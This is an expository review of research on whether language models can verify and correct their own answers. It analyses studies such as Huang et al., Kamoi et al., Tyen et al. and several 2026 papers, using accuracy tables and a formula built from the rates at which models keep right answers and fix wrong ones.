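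The measured gap also depends on how the tester asks for the verdict. For Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, it ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points across three ways of asking. Keeping only answers that passed two of the checks raised it to 7.7 points. A small gap under one prompt may therefore be due to a poor prompt rather than the model's inability to judge.

### Which tasks are easier to check

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path of reasoning steps from the question to the answer, and uses this to explain why checking a solution can be easier than writing one. A model writing a solution has to find a path that works, while a model checking one only has to test whether each step follows from the one before.

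Checking each step helps when a solution is hard to find but its steps are easy to test. It doesn't help with 7 × 12 = 74, because the model can only check that single step by calculating it again. Lu and colleagues make the same point about multiplying matrices, where they see no shortcut for checking the result. In their tests of 37 models on nine datasets, the gains from checking were larger for math problems, Sudoku and 3-SAT than for questions about common sense, social science and specialist science, because checking an answer to those questions takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

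A model may be unable to use a shortcut for checking answers even when one exists. Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but most models gained nothing from using their own verdicts to select answers. Qwen2-7B solved 2 percent of the puzzles, and its verdicts did not help. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8 percent, and selecting by its verdicts raised that to 25.8 percent. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked math in training but little checked Sudoku, so smaller models have to work out how to check a grid and can't.

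Researchers dispute whether models judge answers better than they produce them when the task is factual recall. Song and colleagues expected no gap, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2-72B answered 41 percent correctly, and using its own verdicts on its answers raised that by less than a third of a percentage point. No model in the Qwen2 family gained a full percentage point.

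*The Future of Facts* reports that eight open models, while learning invented facts, could each recognize a fact as true before they could produce it in answer to a question. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while the ability to recognize them declined more slowly and leveled off. The researchers suggest that Song and colleagues missed this gap between recognizing and producing facts because it closes once a model has seen a fact often enough.

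That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2-72B still got most of the questions wrong. It may have known some facts well and others not at all, with few in between. The two studies also tested different things. In *The Future of Facts*, the tester gave the model the right answer and asked whether it was correct. In *Mind the Gap*, the model's judgment could help only if at least one of its own 128 attempts was right. A model that would recognize the right answer but never writes it would therefore show a gap on the first test but not on the second. Such a model could reject each of its own wrong answers and still not produce the right one.

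### Newer models

Asking a reasoning model for a separate verdict on its own answer seems to add little. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained somewhat more. The newer models were much better at solving problems but more inclined to accept their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A count of such phrases is weak evidence of real checking. But if Lu and colleagues are right, a reasoning model can judge well and still show a near-zero gap, because its first answer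 already includes the benefit of its judgment.

The same models were more useful as judges of models from other families (a family is a series, such as Qwen3, that comes in several sizes). Lu and colleagues found that a judge accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled those it was judging. This fits the finding in *Verification Mirage* that models are especially lenient toward their own errors. A model's score for judging other models is therefore not a reliable measure of how useful its verdicts are on its own output.

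*The Future of Facts* also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The researchers asked for each fact, then asked the model to judge the true value and a slightly altered one. The results, in percent, are averages over the three kinds of record at a low reasoning setting:

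| | Produces the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects the altered answer | Average of the two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT 5.4** | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 |
| **GPT 5.4 nano** | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 |

The difference between the last column and the first is misleading, because guessing would score 50 percent on the verdicts. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest difference, 39 points, although its verdicts are worse than guessing. It also declined to answer many of the questions but always gave a verdict.

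The larger models' verdicts contain information that their answers lack. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013. It accepted the true score 80 percent of the time and rejected an altered one 88 percent of the time. If it judged a true score and an altered one separately, it would accept only the true one in about 70 percent of cases and only the altered one in about 2 percent, assuming that the two verdicts are independent. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

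These percentages don't carry over to the model's own mistakes. If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers as well as it judged the altered ones, and were equally likely to get every question right, trying again until it accepted an answer would raise its overall score from 45 to about 65 percent. But the researchers made the altered answers by changing a number at random, and the model may be worse at rejecting a wrong score it produced itself.

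GPT 5.4 produced 45 percent of these facts correctly at both the low and medium reasoning settings. When judging answers, it accepted more of the right ones at the medium setting, 90 percent instead of 82, but rejected slightly fewer of the altered ones, 61 percent instead of 64. Most of the change came from accepting answers more often, whether right or altered.

Getting better at answering does not reliably make a model better at judging. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to solve math problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose by 4.4 points for the largest model, barely changed for the smallest, and fell by 4.6 points for the middle one.

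## Testing self-correction without outside help

The tests described so far used a model's verdicts only to choose among answers it had already written. A test of intrinsic self-correction requires the model to write a better answer. In the standard procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and revises it, and the tester compares the accuracy of the first and last answers.

### What happened when models reviewed their answers

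Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on four models in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people and each bag costs $2, so the total is 16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which gave $18. The researchers then prompted it to review its answer and find problems. GPT-3.5 replied that it had been wrong to say that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest. It then multiplied 16 by 3/4, got $24, and repeated that figure when they asked for an improved answer.

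The test counts this as a success, but the model described its mistake wrongly. The problem does give 0.75 bags per invited guest, and the real error was subtracting the absent guests twice. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model found its errors.

Accuracy did not rise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices each.

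| | Math: first answer | Revised once | Revised twice | Common sense: first answer | Revised once | Revised twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 (June 2023)** | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| **GPT-4 (August 2023)** | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| **GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023)** | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| **Llama-2-70B chat (2023)** | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

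Only GPT-3.5 answered the full question sets. The other models answered 200 questions from each, so a drop of one percentage point is two questions. The smaller drops could be due to chance, but those for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions, are far too large to be.

Accuracy fell because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, and suggested that a good first prompt already produces a model's best answer. A request to review adds no information about the problem, but the added text may bias the model towards a different answer.

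### Labels that tell the model when to stop

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same questions, but they used oracle labels to request revisions of wrong answers only. When Huang and colleagues did the same, accuracy rose instead of falling. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on math and from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on common sense. GPT-4 improved from 95.5 to 97.5 percent on math and from 82.0 to 85.5 percent on common sense.

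Guessing would produce much of this improvement on the common-sense questions. After a wrong answer, four options remain, and one of them is right. Picking two of the four at random, one per round, would find the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers. It would raise GPT-4's score from 82 to 91 percent, above the 85.5 that GPT-4 reached by reviewing its answers.

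### A first prompt that leaves something out

Self-correction can also look effective because the first prompt was poor. In Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, a model writes feedback on its own output and revises it, often several times. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback step had the model identify the missing ones. The share of concepts included rose from 44 to 67 percent.

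Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, and concept coverage rose from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they told the model in the first prompt to include all the concepts, its first text covered 81.8 percent, and revising it with the Self-Refine prompts lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. The original gain had come from an instruction that the model could have received at the start.

Self-Refine's largest gains came on tasks scored by preference. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints the 2023 results, in which GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on dialogue responses and from 27.3 to 36.0 on code optimization, with more modest gains on reasoning tasks. A model can improve a conversational reply without finding anything false in it, so the dialogue result is weak evidence of whether a model can find and fix errors.

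### The same number of fresh attempts

One round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, and two rounds take five. A tester could instead use those calls to get independent answers to the same question and choose the most common one, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. If a model answers the pencil problem with 69, 59 and 69, the vote gives 69, even though the model never reviewed its answers.

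Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on the full set of grade-school math problems:

| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | not applicable | 82.5 |
| **6** | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| **9** | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate did better than a single answer, which was right 76.7 percent of the time, but voting with the same number of responses did better still. A second round of debate added nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain from debate to agreement among several answers rather than to criticism.

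### Sorting the earlier claims

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues applied similar standards to the wider literature. They argue that a test of intrinsic self-correction must start from the best first answer the model can give when it has all the information available during revision. Most of the positive results they examined came from tests that did not meet this requirement or that relied on correct answers.

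RCI and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, relied on oracle labels, which are the known correct answers. RCI revised an answer only if it was wrong, and Reflexion based its feedback on whether the answer matched the correct one. Self-Refine used weak initial prompts on several tasks. Some included worked examples with the wrong target labels, while the revision prompts used appropriate ones. Studies of harmful text often had a related flaw, because the researchers did not ask for harmless text until the revision stage. RARR, a method for correcting factual claims, used a search engine to revise answers but not to write them. This may produce a useful system, but comparing the answers before and after revision exaggerates how much revision itself helps.

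Kamoi and colleagues accepted that self-correction had succeeded on some tasks where checking is unusually easy. Chain-of-Verification, for example, has a model answer a request such as naming politicians born in New York, and then check each name with a separate question. Checking one person's birthplace is easier than producing a whole list without mistakes. For general tasks, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model improved its best first answers using only feedback it was prompted to write.

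"When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" (Kamoi et al., 2024) identifies feedback as the weak point, since studies widely agree that models can revise well when the feedback is reliable. Kamoi et al. recommend measuring the accuracy of the feedback directly, which requires testing detection and repair separately.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) disputed the negative results in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. They argued that telling a model to "find problems" with its answer implies that the answer has some. In their example, a model is asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, and correctly chooses "field". When told to find problems, it writes that snakes also live in forests. When told to improve its answer, it switches to "tropical forest".

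Their neutral prompts instead ask the model to verify whether its response is the most appropriate answer, and then to answer the original question. They also set the temperature to zero, so that chance would not flip the model's decisions. On average over six sets of questions, all four models improved slightly:

| | First answer | Revised with Huang and colleagues' prompts | Revised with neutral prompts |
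|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 74.8 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| **GPT-4-Turbo** | 89.1 | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 55.2 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 73.8 | 62.1 | 74.8 |

Temperature does not explain much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues had already used a temperature of zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and both models lost accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions, the wording of the prompt made a much larger difference than temperature. The "find problems" prompts lowered accuracy by 7.6 points at temperature zero and 8.8 at temperature one, while neutral prompts raised it by 0.1 points at temperature zero and lowered it by 1.9 at temperature one.

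The counts behind these percentages show what the wording changed. This is what GPT-3.5 did with its answers to 1,221 common-sense questions at temperature zero:

| | "Find problems" prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Right, and stayed right** | 778 | 916 |
| **Right, made wrong** | 149 | 11 |
| **Wrong, made right** | 32 | 12 |
| **Wrong, changed to another wrong answer** | 43 | 17 |
| **Wrong, unchanged** | 219 | 265 |

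With the "find problems" prompts, GPT-3.5 changed 16 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 11 percent of its wrong answers. With the neutral prompts, those figures were 1 percent and 4 percent, for a net gain of one question. The model kept more of its right answers under the neutral prompts mainly because it changed fewer answers, and it left 265 of 294 wrong answers unchanged.

On grade-school math, GPT-3.5 improved more with the "find problems" prompts than with the neutral ones. With the neutral prompts, it fixed 4 wrong answers out of 295 and made no correct answers wrong. With the "find problems" prompts, it fixed 17 and made 9 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 8 rather than 4.

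Some of the larger gains start from suspiciously low first scores. On 200 common-sense questions, revision raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 81 to 84.5 percent at temperature zero. But at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5, its first answers scored 86.5 percent, and revision added nothing at 0.3 and half a point at 0.5. On grade-school math, revision raised the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 74.5 to 88.6 percent, but the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2 percent on its first try. The larger model probably started about 11 points behind because it had trouble with the prompt or the answer format, and a second prompt could fix that without the model finding any error in its reasoning.

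Liu and colleagues suggest that self-correction can improve answers without the model finding errors because, like chain of thought, it gives the model more text to work from before its final answer. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4 percent on common-sense questions when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Its score rose to 75.9 percent when it then reviewed its answers, reasoning before it gave a verdict. It reached the same score when the first prompt asked for reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not compare revision with majority voting.

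Their results are good evidence that Huang and colleagues' prompts caused many of the losses, but much weaker evidence that the models could repair their mistakes.

### Predicting accuracy from two rates

A change in accuracy combines two opposite effects, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, separate. Let k be the share of right answers that stay right after a revision, and c the share of wrong answers that become right. If a share Aₜ of the answers is right after t rounds, then one more round gives

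Aₜ₊₁ = k × Aₜ + c × (1 − Aₜ)

The first term counts the right answers that the model keeps, and the second counts the wrong ones that it fixes. Accuracy stops changing at the level L where the two effects balance, so that L = k × L + c × (1 − L). Solving for L gives

L = c / (1 − k + c)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from L by k − c. After t rounds,

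Aₜ = L + (k − c)ᵗ × (A₀ − L)

where A₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. As long as k − c is between 0 and 1, accuracy moves steadily towards L.

Suppose that in each round a model keeps 95 percent of its right answers and fixes 20 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then moves toward L = 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 80 percent. At that level, out of 100 answers, the model spoils 4 of the 80 right ones and fixes 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy stays the same. If the model starts at 70 percent, one round raises its accuracy to 0.95 × 70 + 0.20 × 30 = 72.5 percent. If it starts at 90 percent, one round lowers its accuracy to 0.95 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 87.5 percent. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 80 percent.

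The same ability to revise can improve accuracy on hard questions and reduce it on easy ones, because a model that is already right 90 percent of the time has nine correct answers it could wrongly change for every error it could fix.

The formula also shows how much an oracle label adds. With a label, the model never revises a right answer, so k is 1 and L is 100 percent, even if the model rarely fixes an error. In the example, one round with labels would raise accuracy from 70 to 76 percent instead of 72.5, and from 90 to 92 percent instead of lowering it to 87.5.

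The formula gives a level of about 40 percent for the "find problems" prompts and about 77 percent for the neutral ones when applied to Liu and colleagues' counts for GPT-3.5. The model started at 75.9 percent. If the rates stayed the same, further rounds with the neutral prompts would never raise its score by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues tested their predictions over five rounds on some combinations of eight models and eight question sets. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The curves they predicted from a single round closely matched the measured ones. When they artificially set Llama 3's starting accuracy to values from 0 to 100 percent, its accuracy converged to the same level each time. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama 3's accuracy on grade-school math fell from round to round, as the formula predicts when a model starts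 above L.

The predictions assume that the two rates stay constant, which they may not. A fix rate of 20 percent could mean that every wrong answer has a one-in-five chance of being fixed in each round. It could also mean that the model always fixes the same fifth of its errors and never the rest, in which case a second round would fix none of the original errors that remain. The rates also depend on the model, prompt and questions, so a tester can't assume they apply to a new task.

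The rates at which a model keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones also do not show that it judged its first answer. Yang and colleagues prompted for a revision only by asking the question again. Suppose half the questions are easy for a model and half are hard, and it gets the easy ones right in 90 percent of attempts and the hard ones in 10 percent. If it ignored its first answer and started again, it would keep 82 percent of its right answers, because most of them would be to easy questions, and fix 18 percent of its wrong ones, leaving its accuracy at 50 percent.

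According to *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Liu and Meng (2026) also define the same two rates, an error correction rate and an error introduction rate, and use them in a two-state Markov model. In this model, an answer is either right or wrong, and its chance of changing depends only on its current state, as in the formula above. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes self-correction in terms of control engineering, with errors as a disturbance and the correction prompt as an input meant to bring the output to a stable, correct state. It proposes measuring how often answers converge, overshoot and oscillate, because final accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that settles on an answer from one that keeps switching. It also criticizes methods that can't return to an earlier answer after a bad revision.

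### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on grade-school math from 86.5 to 91.7 percent, but asking for step-by-step reasoning at the start raised it to 92.0. On MATH, a harder dataset, Self-Refine reached 81.8 percent, compared with 75.1 for the basic prompt and 72.6 for step-by-step reasoning. A version of Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the six datasets tested.

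The largest gain is also the least convincing. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. But GPQA questions have four options, so a model that saw the options and guessed would score about 25 percent. A first score below that suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring, and the second prompt may simply have fixed it.

Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed and spoiled answers with Chain-of-Verification. Over three sets, it fixed 40.8 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5 percent of right ones, which they took as evidence of effective correction. Whether these rates help depends on the starting score. At the scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the basic prompt, its rates for each set would give:

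| | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | First score | Predicted score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA (science)** | 31.6 | 8.1 | 32.3 | 51.1 |
| **AQUA (math)** | 36.0 | 8.0 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| **HotpotQA (general knowledge)** | 52.1 | 6.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 |

On HotpotQA, the model fixed more than half of its errors, but its accuracy would barely rise because it was already close to the level at which self-correction spoils as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones.

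For models with built-in reasoning, Tie and colleagues found mostly small gains from self-correction. They included DeepSeek-V3 in this group because its training drew on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its scores changed little on most datasets. Like Lu and colleagues, they suggest that such models already correct themselves before they answer. CorrectBench used the basic prompt and step-by-step reasoning as baselines, but not majority voting.

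Stav and colleagues reported the clearest gains, having tested newer models in 2026 at temperature zero and without oracle labels. They expected revision to work best where a model can check its answer against explicit conditions, as in Boolean satisfiability. They also used expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where no such check is available. In the table, spoiled answers are recalculated as a percentage of those that were right at first, and fixed answers as a percentage of those that were wrong at first.

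| | First score | Revised score | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfiability** | | | | |
| Mistral Large (version 2512) | 34.6 | 65.0 | 6 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 0 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 1 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 1 | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
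| Mistral Large (version 2512) | 9.5 | 12.5 | 63 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 77 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 63 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 27 | 16 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but for different reasons. On satisfiability, the models kept nearly all their right answers and fixed at least half of the wrong ones, as one would expect if they checked each answer and revised only those that failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned more than half of its right answers. Their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only about a quarter of its right answers, so its 2.5-point gain looks more like the result of guessing again than of correcting errors.

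Results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, also support the link between gains from self-correction and ease of checking. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to verify an answer to each task. Tasks with higher ratings tended to show larger average gains (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gains were smaller than on satisfiability. On the open-ended tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9 to 82.3 percent. Revision could also lower scores. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

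These results refute the general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without outside help, at least for problems whose answers they can check. They don't show that reviewing an answer is a better use of computation than trying again. Stav and colleagues did not test majority voting, and a second pass at a satisfiability problem lets a model search further for a solution as well as check its first one.

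## Separating the finding of an error from its repair

A before-and-after score can't show why a model leaves an error in place. Suppose two models each fix 20 of their 100 wrong answers. Model A flags 20 answers and repairs every one. Model B flags all 100 and repairs 20. Their scores are identical, but model A would gain from better checking and model B from better problem-solving.

The share of wrong answers that a model fixes is

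share fixed = d × r + (1 − d) × u

where d is the share of wrong answers it flags, r is the share of flagged answers it repairs, and u is the share of unflagged answers it repairs anyway, for example by re-solving. A tester can estimate all three by recording a verdict on each answer before asking for a revision. Another method is to give the model the number of the first wrong step and see whether it can then produce a right answer.

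### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can locate an error and whether they can fix it. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and Dyck languages, in which the solver closes a sequence of brackets in the right order. For four of the tasks, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program did this for the bracket task.

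Knowing where a mistake lies is different from knowing the right answer, as Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* For example, one solution sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step wrongly leaves out "hypochlorite", giving the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", but the final answer includes the missing word and is correct.

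Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, reaching 52.9 percent accuracy when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own solutions, reached 24.7 percent at best. Asking for written reasoning about each step helped on some tasks and hurt on others, raising GPT-4's score from 65 to 91 percent on tracking objects but lowering it from 68 to 10 percent on logical deduction. Accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell considerably as the number of queries grew. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra query gives a model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

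A model could also detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. In word sorting, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88 on a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where calling every answer wrong would score 78. It correctly identified the step containing the error in only 36 percent of those solutions.

### Supplying the true location

To test repair alone, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 a fresh start at the point where its solution first went wrong:

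1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature zero.
2. The software looks up the first wrong step and deletes it, along with everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes eight new versions of that step at temperature one, and the software keeps one that differs from the original.
4. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step at temperature zero.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The results, in percent, were:

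| | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word sorting** | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| **Tracking objects** | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| **Logical deduction** | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| **Arithmetic** | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 8.9 |
| **Dyck languages** | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

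Some solutions with right answers also contained a mistake, so their answers could change. The figures for right answers that became wrong are rough because each task had fewer than 90 solutions with right answers.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction, and others still rely on this result. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites it when calling location "the binding constraint". Models fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many answers when given the true location of a mistake as when given a random one.

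Most wrong answers stayed wrong even after a restart from the true location of the error. Averaged over the five tasks, such a restart fixed 28 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for a restart from a random step. A second restart might have fixed some of the rest, because the new solution could go wrong at a later step and the procedure allowed only one.

The procedure also requires less of the model than the word "correct" suggests. PaLM 2 never saw its mistake and wasn't told it had made one. It continued from the correct steps before the mistake, while the software kept it from repeating the step that had failed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calls success in this setting "perhaps unsurprising", since it takes only the abilities that produced the first solution. So the experiment shows that PaLM 2 could sometimes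 re-solve the rest of a problem, which is different from using knowledge of an error to repair it.

An imperfect error locator can still be useful. Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying accuracy and found that, on most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once accuracy reached about 60 to 70 percent. GPT-4's overall accuracy at locating errors was below that range. They also trained a small classifier on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. Its scores were below the range too, but it beat prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks.

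The starting score matters here too. With the true error locations, the rates for tracking objects would raise a score of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower a score of 99 percent to 92.8 percent.

### Missing errors with a solution in view

A model might fail to locate an error simply because it can't solve the problem. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this by showing models a correct reference solution beside the faulty one. They used 1,002 faulty solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to more advanced ones. In a third version of the test, the model first rewrote the faulty solution, using the reference to correct it while keeping its method, and then compared the two. The table shows how often four of the six models named the first wrong step, in percent:

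| | Grade school: no reference | With reference | With rewritten solution | Advanced: no reference | With reference | With rewritten solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LearnLM 1.5 Pro** | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B-Math** | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

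A random guess would be right 18.3 percent of the time on the grade-school problems and 9.5 percent on the advanced ones. The reference helped most models, but the best model still missed more than a third of the grade-school errors and half of the advanced ones.

Comparing a faulty solution with a reference doesn't always reveal the error, because the two may solve the problem in different ways. In one example, the faulty solution introduces an unknown and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and uses no unknown. A model has to work out which steps correspond before it can find where the solutions differ. This explains why a rewritten solution, which follows the faulty one more closely, often helped more than the original reference.

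Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for math, did worse than the others even though it solved the problems well. When it rewrote a faulty solution, it often left the wrong step in place and changed later steps until the final answer matched the reference. In one case it did this even though it had gotten the same step right when solving the problem alone. Across all six models, success at solving a problem was only weakly related to success at locating the error in someone else's solution.

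These tests used older models and text that the models did not write. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a harder version of the bracket task. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes this version as identifying the first mistake in a reasoning trace. The two best models scored 56 and 55 percent, and no other model scored above 18.

### When changed answers count as detection

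Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, place the main failure in repair. They studied intrinsic self-correction and multi-agent debate, and sorted what a model does with an existing answer into four types:

- **Boundary:** the answer is right and the model keeps it.
- **Inherit-propagate:** the answer is wrong and the model keeps it.
- **Detect-correct:** the answer is wrong and the model changes it to a right one.
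- **Detect-miscorrect:** the answer is wrong and the model changes it to another wrong one.

Nilayam and colleagues compared 14 combinations of model, question set and method, eight using debate and six using self-correction. Between 53 and 94 percent of changed answers ended up wrong. The lowest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Flash debating graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), and the highest from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, debating grade-school math. The share of answers that models changed varied far more, from 1.3 to 21 percent in the debates. They concluded that detection depends on the model and the task, and that the revision that follows is usually wrong.

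Their data do not establish this, because any changed answer counts as a detection. A model that solves the problem again without judging its first answer counts as detecting an error whenever the two results differ. So does a model that only changes notation, since the software treated a switch from 12π to 37.7 as a revision. A model that calls its answer wrong but then repeats it counts as having detected nothing.

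The rate of wrong revisions also includes both miscorrections and right answers that the model changed to wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues count the latter but say they make up less than 2 percent of all changes. Their results for GPT-4.1 on the science questions contradict this. In self-correction, the model changed 126 answers, or 21.65 percent, which implies a total of about 582. Of the changed answers, 34 percent, or 43, ended up right. If almost all 126 had been wrong at first, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. Instead, it fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers.

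For that to happen, about 55 right answers must have become wrong. The 126 changes then break down roughly as follows:

| | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| **Right answer made wrong** | 55 |
| **Wrong answer made right** | 43 |
| **Wrong answer changed to another wrong one** | 28 |

The counts are approximate because the software could not read every answer, but unreadable answers were too few to explain the whole discrepancy. On these figures, GPT-4.1 fixed about 61 percent of the wrong answers it changed, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking at random among the three remaining options. Its main problem was changing too many right answers, which is a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than a failure of repair.

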